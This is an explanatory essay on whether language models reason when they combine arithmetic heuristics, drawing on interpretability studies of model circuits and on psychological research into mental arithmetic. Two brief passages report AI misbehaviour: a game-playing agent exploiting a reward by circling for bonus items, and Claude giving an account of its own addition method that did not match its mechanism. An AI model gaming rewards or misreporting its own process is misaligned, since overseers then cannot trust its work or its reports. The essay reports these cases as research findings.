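# Human reliance on heuristics and the double-standard argument about reasoning in language models

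## What is the double-standard argument?

Students learn in school to add 36 and 59 by starting with the units. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add it to the 3 and the 5, which gives 95. A language model (a neural network that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time) doesn't have to use this method, and neither does an adult, who may well add 60 to 36 and subtract 1.

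Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, report that some models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules learned in training, a mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues named a "bag of heuristics". Some readers conclude that such models do not reason. According to the double-standard argument, it is inconsistent to hold rules of thumb against models but not against people, because people also calculate, judge and infer by them for much of the day, and hardly anyone concludes that people do not reason.

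### The terms

A heuristic is a rule that gives a usually correct answer by using only part of the relevant information. For example, the rule "Two numbers a little under 40 and 60 add up to a little under 100" uses the numbers' approximate size and ignores their final digits. An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps that gives the correct answer for every input in its domain when carried out without error. The school method is an algorithm. The adult's trick is also an algorithm, though less obviously, because adding 60 and subtracting 1 always gives the same result as adding 59. The trick saves effort, but it is not a heuristic in this sense. People often confuse the two when they talk loosely about "mental shortcuts".

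Heuristics can also be combined. Suppose one rule estimates that 36 + 59 is in the nineties, and another uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Neither rule gives the sum alone, but together they leave only 95. If the estimate is off by ten, the answer is 85 or 105, which is wrong but has the right last digit. If the estimate is always off by less than five, the two rules together always give the right answer, and the combination is then hard to distinguish from an algorithm.

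A model produces each piece of text, or token, in one forward pass, which is a single run of the network with no written intermediate steps. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and later passes can draw on them. The nearest human counterpart to a single pass is mental arithmetic, and the nearest to a chain of thought is working on paper. A comparison can go wrong just by mismatching them. According to theoretical work cited in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. The paper also cites experiments in which prompting models to think step by step substantially improved the results. Its human example is a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and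 paper.

### Competence and performance

A system can give a wrong answer despite having the ability in question, or a right answer without having it. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms "competence" and "performance" into linguistics in 1965, and Firestone applied them to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). In Firestone's wording, competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so poor motor control may explain the dropping better than ignorance does.

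Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

Saying that a network "knows" something already assumes a good deal, so Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without that word. Performance is how close a system's behaviour comes to a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers who study models use the distinction almost entirely to discount good results, and seldom ask whether a bad result has some incidental cause. In one study they cite, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant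 subjects in nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Critics of language models have also used the distinction to argue that the models have no place in linguistic theory, because they capture patterns of usage and not the competence of speakers. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) suggests that this dismissal may be premature.

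### Three meanings of "reasoning"

"Reasoning" has no agreed definition. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the capabilities of models without elaborating. *LLMs Do Not Reason Like Humans, But They Can Deliver Reasoning-Like Performance*, from the trade publication Enterprise AI World, takes the opposite view but acknowledges that people use the word inconsistently. Much of the dispute depends on which of three meanings is intended.

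Under an outcome definition, a system reasons if it reliably solves problems that require several steps of inference, regardless of how it solves them. Mondorf and Plank (2024) object in their survey of the field, *Beyond Accuracy*, that most evaluations score answers but do little to examine the process that produced them.

Under a broad definition, reasoning is any systematic process for getting from information to a conclusion, including the use of heuristics. Mukherjee and Chang (2024) use this definition in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, where they propose a programme of "heuristic reasoning" in opposition to the picture of AI systems as pure emulators of logic.

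Under a strict definition, reasoning means following steps that are valid whatever the problem is about. Carrying the 1 counts because it works for any digits, unlike a rule about numbers a little under 40 and 60.

### The argument in steps

1. Language models solve some tasks by combining heuristics.
2. According to the proposed standard, a system that solves a task by combining heuristics is not reasoning.
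3. People solve many of the same tasks by combining heuristics.
4. People reason.
5. So the standard is wrong, or its defenders apply it to models and not to people.

The conclusion follows only if premise 4 means that people reason while solving the tasks in premise 3. If it means only that people sometimes reason, a critic can accept it and the premises before it without contradiction, because people could reason when they prove theorems but not when they add in their heads.

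The contradiction follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 alone, so it would exist even in a world without language models. Premise 1 explains why anyone proposed the standard. If a model added by an exact algorithm, the standard would not exclude it on that task, and nobody would dispute that case.

Given premise 3, none of the three definitions makes premises 2 and 4 both true. Under the strict definition, premise 2 is true, but premise 4 is doubtful for exactly the tasks that matter. Under the broad definition, premise 4 holds, but premise 2 is plainly false. Under the outcome definition, premise 2 fails because the mechanism doesn't matter. A critic who wants to keep both premises has to judge the model by the strict definition and the person by the broad one. The argument is meant to expose this double standard, which is easy to apply without noticing.

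### Three ways to resist it

One reply is that "heuristic" in premise 1 means something that components of a network do, while in premise 3 it means a rule that a person follows, and perhaps can state and drop. If so, we can't learn anything about the network's heuristics from facts about people's. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives this reply some support in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, where she warns that tests designed for people rest on assumptions that can fail for AI systems, whose mechanisms include memorisation, approximate retrieval and the exploitation of shortcuts.

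A critic who says that human heuristics differ from a network's has to explain what a person's heuristic has that the network's lacks, and why reasoning depends on it. Some differences do not matter to reasoning. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner remarks that nobody should fault an artificial system for needing an external supply of electricity. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the habit of treating any departure from the human mechanism as disqualifying.

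A critic can also deny that people rely on heuristics alone. An adult who guesses 85 can work through the sum on paper, carry the 1 and correct the answer. On this view, the person and the model may both use heuristics on a given occasion, but the person can also use an algorithm. This reply is better than the first because it names an ability that plausibly has something to do with reasoning. It also changes the test from whether a system combined heuristics on some task to whether it can do anything else when they fail. A finding about one forward pass can't show whether a model can do this, just as an adult's mental arithmetic doesn't show what she can do on paper.

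The remaining option is to accept that much human thought is not reasoning either, including that of the adult who gets to 95 by feel. This position is consistent and avoids the charge of a double standard, but "reasoning" then covers much less of what people do all day. Buckner describes a parallel case. Some critics of neural networks held that "real" learning requires the learner to be able to demonstrate what it has learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student might in a proof. He points out that, by that test, children do not really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects. The strict critic of models may accept the equivalent result for arithmetic, but the statement that a model does not reason when it adds then loses most of its interest, because it no longer distinguishes models from people.

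If none of these replies works and the argument is sound, it shows only that a model's use of combined heuristics is not enough to establish that it does not reason. The fact that people combine heuristics and reason does not imply that anything which combines heuristics reasons. A simple spam filter adds up points for suspicious words, each a weak and fallible sign, and very few people would say that it reasons. Showing that a model does requires a positive account of what reasoning takes and evidence that the model meets it. Buckner is similarly careful in his defence of neural networks, where he rebuts four common criticisms but says outright that this does not establish a deep similarity between the networks and human minds.

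### Where the charge comes from

The double-standard argument is older than language models and comes from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the field's founders, held that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if a lower one will fairly account for it. This rule, known as Morgan's canon, guards against anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting animals with human traits on thin evidence. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Buckner argued that the canon does not protect against a different bias, which he called anthropofabulation.

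The bias has two parts. The first is to define a vague psychological term by what people can do, so that only human-level abilities count. The second is an exaggerated idea of what people typically do. Buckner allows that the first might sometimes be defensible by itself. Together, they set a standard that most people would usually fail to meet, and critics then apply it to animals as the ordinary human standard.

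His main case is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees have some success responding to what a rival can see when they compete, but mostly fail when the situation calls for cooperation. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli deny that these successes show a theory of mind, which they think requires representing mental states explicitly and reasoning about their causal role across very different situations. Yet Buckner notes that Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on that ability in most of their everyday dealings with one another. Replacing "theory of mind" with "reasoning" and "chimpanzees" with "models" gives premises 2 to 4.

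Buckner proposes correcting the double standard with a principle from David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that for any mental operation common to people and animals "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". Buckner takes this to require criteria that can be applied fairly to both sides, equal scepticism towards both, and a bar that children and ordinary adults would clear. The result still depends on which people set the bar, since nearly every animal would pass a theory-of-mind test based on what a six-month-old can do, but none would pass one based on a twenty-year-old. Buckner offers no general rule for making this choice and relies on case-by-case judgement. Arithmetic raises the same difficulty, because a bookkeeper with a pencil would set a very different standard from a shopper in a queue.

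In the 2021 article, Buckner argued that critics of deep neural networks apply a double standard. OpenAI had reported that a network playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus items, and never finished the race. Critics took this kind of behaviour as a sign that such networks exploit the reward and understand nothing of the task. Buckner compared it to *Fallout 4* players who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points, though nobody infers that these players misunderstood the game. He is also suspicious of the words "genuine" and "real" in front of "learning" or "intelligence", because critics can make the words more demanding each time a machine meets the previous test.

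Buckner's argument does not automatically carry over to language models. He sets aside language, along with composing new representations, transfer to radically different tasks, and causal inference, which are close to the centre of any dispute about reasoning. He expects the same biases to appear in those areas but does not argue for it. He also grants that a critic with an inflated picture of people can still happen to be right, so showing that a verdict is biased does not show that it is false. His closest remark to the present dispute is about mathematics. He reports research finding that, even in mathematical demonstration, typical students relied on perception and pattern-matching more than one would have guessed without studying them.

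## How do language models add numbers?

The double-standard argument starts from the claim that models solve some tasks by combining heuristics, and much of the most detailed evidence for that claim comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models they studied do sums by combining many narrow rules they have memorised, each covering some of the possible sums. This is in between learning a general method and memorising sums from the training text.

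The team studied four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and the model had to produce the answer as the next token, in one forward pass. With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, compared with 30% and 4% for Pythia-6.9B and 23% and 9% for GPT-J. The team studied Llama3-8B in the most detail and reports similar mechanisms in the other three.

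### Finding the circuit

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers, which contain thousands of neurons and process the information at each position. A circuit is the subset of these components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task.

To find the circuit for arithmetic, the team used activation patching. They ran the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the output of every component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with the stored one. If the replacement makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable, that component matters to the calculation. The score for each component averages the two relative changes:

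E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

Here P is the probability of an answer before patching and P\* the probability afterwards. A patch that doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 scores 1, and a patch that changes nothing scores 0.

The high-scoring components form a fairly simple route. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A simple classifier trained to read the answer from the network's internal activity succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

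The team tested the circuit by ablation, which means disabling chosen components to see what the network can no longer do. They replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic prompts, so that it carried no information about the particular problem. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives, scaled so that 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the intact model. The circuit scored 0.96 on average, and 0.90 for multiplication. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. The team built and tested the circuit only on prompts that the model answers correctly, so these figures describe only how it gets answers right.

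### Working through 226 − 68

Each neuron responds strongly to some prompts and weakly to others. Its response scales a fixed list of numbers, called its output vector, and the layer adds up the scaled vectors from all its neurons. Many of these vectors raise the scores of particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues found one neuron that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another responds when the result ends in 8. Some neurons depend on only one of the two numbers. One responds when dividing the second number by 50 leaves a remainder between 5 and 25, as with 68, which leaves 18. Such a neuron often doesn't favour any answer directly, but produces output that later layers use.

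As a simplified example of how the scores add up, suppose four rules apply to 226 − 68 and each gives one point to every answer that fits it. The range and last-digit rules below match neurons the team found for this prompt. The other two are types of rule the team found in the network. The equal points are made up for the example.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
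| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Each rule fits more than one number, but only 158 satisfies all four. Any number that ends in 8 is even, so 158 would still score highest without the parity rule, though the rule widens its lead over nearby odd numbers such as 157. Without the tens-digit rule, however, 158 and 168 would tie.

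The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiation, so an answer that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. If each rule added three points, 158 would score three points higher than 168 and be about 20 times as probable. Many small contributions can therefore make one answer much more probable than the others, but the network can get the answer wrong when the contributions are too small.

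To find out how common such rules are, the team compared the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers with a list of candidate rules. If a rule covered 500 prompts, for example, they took the 500 prompts on which a neuron contributed most and counted how many the rule covered. If it covered at least 60% of them, they labeled the neuron with that rule. They classified 91% of the neurons into types: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, identical operands and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results.

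The 60% threshold is lenient, so the labels are approximate. Some neurons also have several labels. For example, one addition neuron that mostly promotes numbers around 254 has the labels "result between 240 and 270", "result between 250 and 300" and "tens digit is 5". Whether it implements three heuristics or one imprecise heuristic that promotes numbers in the mid-250s depends partly on how we describe it.

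### Removing the rules

To test whether the rules that neurons appear to follow affect the answer, the team switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts where the heuristic should apply, and by less on other prompts. The model still answered most prompts correctly because, as the table shows, other rules also favour the right answer. Some of the neurons also fail to respond to prompts that their rule should cover, so switching them off has less effect.

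In a further test, the team used only the operands and the correct result of each sum to predict which neurons should matter for it, then disabled those neurons. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. They repeated the test on saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. In every version from the earliest that was good at arithmetic, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on sums the model had got right before. If an exact method had been working in parallel, the model should still have got at least some of those sums right.

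The team found no sign that the model's mistakes came from missing rules. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. A small average difference between two samples of 50 can't explain every error.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so the network's own divisions may be different. A more important limit is that Llama3 reads any whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token, so 226 reaches the network as one symbol rather than as a 2, a 2 and a 6. Column addition needs separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to it. The team says that analysing such models could lead to different conclusions.

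The paper compares the models with children learning vertical addition, the written method with carrying, but not with adults adding in their heads. The finding that Llama3-8B does not use the school method therefore doesn't establish how far it differs from people doing the same task under similar conditions.

### The route to 36 + 59

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model adds 36 and 59 to get 95. They studied features rather than single neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name.

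One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the final digits, 6 and 9. A feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

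Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, contrasts this with two other methods the model might have used, recalling the sum from an enormous memorised table or working it out longhand as taught in school. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the longhand method, which did not match the actual mechanism.

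The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding the volume number gives a year that ends in 5, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. A rule that the model had only memorised from printed sums probably wouldn't be active in these contexts.

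This evidence is less systematic than the evidence on Llama. Lindsey and colleagues trace features in a "replacement model", a more readable approximation of the original, and then test the result by intervening in Claude itself. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even the successes capture only a small part of the mechanism. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) provides independent support. It reports the same types of addition features in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including neurons for the last digit of the sum, and also reports a parity neuron.

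### Rules or dials?

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the same kind of network geometrically. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), they argue that models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Position along the spring gives a number's size, and position around the coil gives its remainder when divided by the count of numbers in one turn. If one turn covers ten numbers, then 36, 46 and 56 line up along the spring. On this account, a model adds two numbers by combining their positions to get the position of their sum, which sounds much more like a single method than a bag of rules does.

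The most detailed study of how neurons might do this is *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. They found that the network treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than moving six places around the circle in which models represent the months.

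They tested this by moving internal activity between prompts. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, and activity from the August question made it answer 14 to an ordinary sum. The transfer did not always work. From months to sums, it gave the predicted number in just over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. It also showed that the model had computed the correct sum before giving some wrong answers. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, for example, the model could compute 30 but still fail to name the right month.

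Much of the adding takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. The network uses neurons from this set for all four kinds of question. Disabling these 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into clusters that work like dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. For a number n, the hand of a dial with T positions points at an angle of 360° × n/T, and its coordinates are sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T). For a sum of 14, the hand points to 4 on the dial with ten positions and to 0 on the dial with two. Each neuron in a cluster contributes an arrow whose length depends on the prompt, and these arrows add up to one that points to the sum's position on the dial.

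In principle, the dial of 100 would be enough for any sum below 100, but its positions are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the dial of two, 13 and 14 are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two parity neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as this explanation predicts.

The study partly redescribes the bag of heuristics. A neuron on the dial of ten responds to a last digit, one on the dial of two responds to parity, and one on the dial of 100 responds to a broad band of values. These resemble the digit-pattern, remainder and range rules that Nikankin and colleagues listed, and in both accounts the answer is the sum of many partial contributions. Nikankin and colleagues had already discussed earlier work on such periodic features and considered it a correct but partial view of the mechanism.

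The two accounts conflict over how the rules are related. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of unrelated heuristics. If Feucht and colleagues are right, the addition neurons in layer 18 belong to a system in which each cluster computes one remainder of the sum and supplies what the other clusters leave out. The questions about months even involve two steps in a fixed order, first the sum and then the conversion, so it is hard to call the system a mere bag of heuristics.

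It is less clear how far the conflict extends. Feucht and colleagues studied addition in one model, mainly in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and 16 layers. Nikankin and colleagues also assigned neurons to remainders after division by numbers such as 7, 11 and 13, but Feucht and colleagues could reliably recover only the six dials, all of which suit base ten. The difference may come from the other operations, the other layers or the lenient labels. The dial study doesn't show that multiplication or division is as orderly as addition, or explain how the network turns 14 into February.

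### The same neurons in words and code

A set of rules that depends on a problem being written like "226 − 68 =" would be a poor candidate for reasoning under almost any definition. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama models for this dependence by presenting the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The form clearly affects performance. Llama-3-8B answered 75% of a set of multiplications correctly as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

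Despite these differences, the most important neurons overlap across the three forms. Disabling the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while disabling the same number of random ones had little effect. The researchers also looked for problems that the model solved in one form but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

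Naganna and colleagues infer that failures in one form come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from a separate circuit. The repairs support this, but they are weaker evidence on whether the neurons follow the same rules each time. A successful run on the same two numbers already contains information about the answer, so copying its activity may just supply the answer. A more direct comparison gave mixed results. The sets of rule types assigned to a neuron overlapped substantially between forms, well above chance, but only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set in all three (54% for addition).

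This study extends the bag-of-heuristics framework. The rules operate on quantities that the network has already extracted from quite different kinds of text, so they are more abstract than surface associations. However, all these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how the largest models of 2026 add.

### When do partial rules become an algorithm?

If a dial of ten were always right and an estimate of size were always off by less than five, combining them would give the right answer to every sum in the range they covered. A network also goes through the same layers in the same order each time, so the combination would meet the definition of an algorithm, even though each part is only a heuristic.

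The definition may be too easy to satisfy, since a printed table of every sum up to 300 + 300, with an instruction to find the right row and column, also satisfies it. The table needs 90,601 entries, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 300. The circuit in Llama3-8B covers almost all of these pairs with about 3,200 neurons in its later layers, so it can't have a separate neuron for each pair. Complete coverage of a finite domain is therefore not enough to distinguish a method from a list, and it helps to ask how much shorter the rules are than the list of answers.

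Llama3-8B gets 3% of its additions wrong, so its coverage is incomplete. A forward pass on the same prompt gives essentially the same scores every time, so a wrong answer is what the network computes for that sum, not a one-time slip in carrying out the steps, which the definition would allow. A bookkeeper who forgets to carry a 1 makes that kind of slip, and may get the same sum right a minute later. The model's mechanism is very good at addition within its range but is not an exact algorithm for it.

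A defender of the dial account can reply that adding remainders on several dials is a sound method, but that the trained network implements it slightly imprecisely. Engineers treat a calculator that rounds its last decimal place in much the same way. The finding that wrong answers had enough rules but weak support fits this explanation fairly well. It also fits a bag of unreliable rules, and the experiments so far do not distinguish between the two.

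The school method also works for numbers of any length, because the same carrying step applies to each new column. Neither description of the network gives it this property. The rules in Llama3-8B concern numbers that fit into one token, and nobody has shown that they work for larger numbers, as in 4,821 + 7,396. If an algorithm has to work for numbers of any size, the evidence supports calling these mechanisms heuristic. If it only has to be exact within a limited range, the network's addition comes close enough that the label depends on how one describes the network. The claim that models merely combine heuristics is then less secure for addition than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests.

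## How do people calculate in their heads?

The double-standard argument covers arithmetic only if people, too, do sums by combining heuristics. Psychologists have spent decades timing people as they calculate and asking how they got their answers. Their findings support this premise less than one might expect, because most of the shortcuts people report are exact. People rely more on heuristics to choose a method and to notice a wrong answer.

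### Retrieving, counting and splitting

Adults take longer to add 8 + 9 than 2 + 3, a difference known as the problem-size effect. In *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) found that this happens mainly because people often work out totals greater than 10 in steps, which takes longer than recalling them. Theories of mental arithmetic had long assumed that adults always retrieve the answer from memory, and that larger sums might be slower to retrieve because of how they are stored or because people practise them less.

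The usual procedural strategies are counting and splitting. In *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017) give the example of 5 + 7, which a person can solve by counting on seven from 5, or by splitting the 7 and adding 5 + 5 to get 10, then adding the remaining 2. For 8 + 9, they suggest that adults are more likely to calculate 8 + 10 − 1, while children may use the more demanding 8 + 2 + 7.

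Retrieval is still the most common strategy in later studies. In *Give or Take*, Ayala-Cuesta, Castro and Macizo (2025) gave 50 students in Granada 400 problems such as 61 + 5 and 97 − 5. The students chose between two answers to each problem, then pressed a key to report how they had solved it. For additions, they reported retrieval 63% of the time, counting 24% and splitting 10%. The researchers compare the 63% with 71% retrieval for one-digit sums in work by LeFevre and her colleagues, and 57% for two-digit sums in a study by Lemaire and Arnaud.

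These shares depend on what people mean by remembering, as well as on how reliable their reports are. Few people have probably memorised 61 + 5 as a separate fact. A student who remembers that 1 + 5 is 6 and adds the 60 may well press the key for retrieval, although she has also done some calculation. *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety* calls this mixture "columnar retrieval" in harder additions, meaning that people remember the sum of each column separately. Adults used it in 56% of all trials.

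The operation matters too, though less than textbooks once suggested. Children learn multiplication tables by heart but often learn subtraction by counting, so researchers have treated multiplication as retrieval and subtraction as calculation. An influential theory places retrieval in one brain area, the left angular gyrus, and calculation in another, the intraparietal sulcus. Fresnoza, Christova and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex* by disrupting each area with magnetic pulses and asking 16 volunteers how they had solved each problem. Disrupting the left angular gyrus impaired multiplication whether people retrieved or calculated, and impaired subtraction when they retrieved. Disrupting the left intraparietal sulcus impaired neither operation. The sample was small, but the students in Granada also reported retrieving 64% of their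 subtractions, almost the same share as for addition.

Calculating 8 + 9 as 8 + 10 − 1 is an algorithm, and so is adding 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1. Remembering that 8 + 9 is 17 involves no rule. Neither splitting nor retrieval is therefore a heuristic as defined here, so showing that adults take shortcuts isn't enough to support the double-standard argument.

### How people choose a method

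*Materials count*, a study of young children's addition, lists four strategies: counting all, counting on, splitting and retrieval. To add 4 and 3, a child who counts all counts to 4, then to 3, and then from 1 to 7, while a child who counts on starts from 4 and says 5, 6, 7. Children use several strategies in the same period, although counting gradually gives way to splitting and retrieval. The psychologist Robert Siegler described this pattern as overlapping waves, because each strategy becomes more common and then less common while others are still in use.

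In 1984, Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a model of how children choose between retrieving an answer and counting. In the model, a child's memory links each problem to several answers, some of them wrong, with different strengths. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that for 3 + 5 the link to 8 has a strength of 0.6, and the links to 7 and 9 have strengths of 0.2 each. The child draws an answer from memory, and is more likely to draw one with a stronger link. If the link is stronger than her threshold for confidence, say 0.5, she gives that answer. If she draws 7, the link is too weak, so she tries again or counts. For 6 + 9, her strongest link might be only 0.3, so she would nearly always count.

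Whatever answer a child gives strengthens the link between that answer and the problem. Counting correctly makes her more likely to retrieve the answer from memory next time, while miscounting strengthens a wrong answer. This also explains why children use counting mainly for sums they find hard, without assuming that they first judge how hard a sum is. In a later version of the theory, strategies compete based on how quickly and how often each has worked.

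Adults' strategies keep changing with practice. In *Practice effects on strategy selection and strategy efficiency in simple mental arithmetic (2008)*, practice changed how often people retrieved answers from memory. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski point out in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* that new strategies often save time by replacing several steps with a single retrieval. People who get faster with practice may therefore have changed their method as well as become quicker at the old one.

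Choosing whether to recall or calculate an answer by how strongly it comes to mind is a heuristic, even when the chosen method is exact. That feeling is usually a good sign of whether a person knows the answer, but it can mislead. Metcalfe's (2010) doctoral thesis describes work in which people practised sums such as 3 + 4 and 6 + 9, then solved 4 + 6, which they had not practised. They reported retrieving its answer from memory more often, apparently because the digits looked familiar.

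### Do adults remember 3 + 2 or count it?

Most adults answer 3 + 2 in less than a second and feel that they simply know it. Campbell and Chen defend the traditional view that this impression is correct. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* that adults instead count so fast that they notice only the result.

On the counting account, a person adds 3 and 2 by moving along the number sequence. She holds the 3 in mind as three marks and moves one place for each mark, then does the same for the 2 and arrives at 5. Each step takes a few hundredths of a second. The procedure works only for numbers up to 4, because people can hold only about four items in the focus of attention.

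The main evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet. They timed 90 adults on every sum from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, and looked closely at 51 who said they almost always remembered the answers to small sums. When the two numbers were different and neither was greater than 4, response times rose by about 46 milliseconds for each extra unit in the total, the kind of rise that one more counting step would produce. Response times did not rise with the total for sums with totals from 7 to 10 that included a number greater than 4, excluding those that add 1.

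In 2018, Chen and Campbell argued that the same data contradict the counting account. People answered 1 + 4 about 48 milliseconds faster than 2 + 3, although both should take five steps if people count. Response times also rose steadily up to a total of 8 and fell only at 9 and 10, so there may be no boundary at the number 4. Chen and Campbell suggested that people remember sums to 10 especially well, and that sums to 9 may benefit from being close to 10. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that people were no faster on sums to 10 than on sums to 9. They also ask why sums to 11, which are just as close to 10, were much slower.

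Retrieval can also make response times rise. In Campbell's "network interference" model, a problem activates many stored facts that resemble it, and these compete until one is strong enough to become the answer. The competition takes longer for larger totals because they are harder to tell apart, since 12 and 13 are proportionally closer than 2 and 3. A simulation of the model closely reproduced the response times for the smallest sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet object that the model predicts a similar rise for the other small sums, where they found none.

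The best evidence that adults retrieve sums from memory comes from studies of practice. If adults use one fast counting procedure, practising 4 + 3 should also make them faster at 3 + 2. Campbell and his colleagues repeatedly found that it does not. Practice carried over between sums that add zero, which people can solve by a rule, and between problems such as B + 5 = G, where they must count through the alphabet. Thevenot and Barrouillet do not address these findings in their reply.

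The question is still open because the two sides disagree about differences of a few hundredths of a second, which a few slow, deliberate counts could distort. In the 2016 experiment, people reported their strategies only after going through the whole set of sums six times, so some may have counted early on and remembered the answers later. Asking people whether they counted can't settle the question, since both theories predict that they will say they just remembered. If the counting theory is right, adults carry out an exact algorithm without noticing.

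### Wrong answers and quick checks

Multiplication mistakes are more informative than correct answers about how people retrieve answers from memory. In a study by Campbell and Graham, adults solved all the one-digit problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and most of their mistakes were correct answers to another problem with a number in common, such as answering 7 × 8 with 63, which is 7 × 9. Domahs and colleagues later reanalysed similar data and found that most wrong answers had the same tens digit as the right one.

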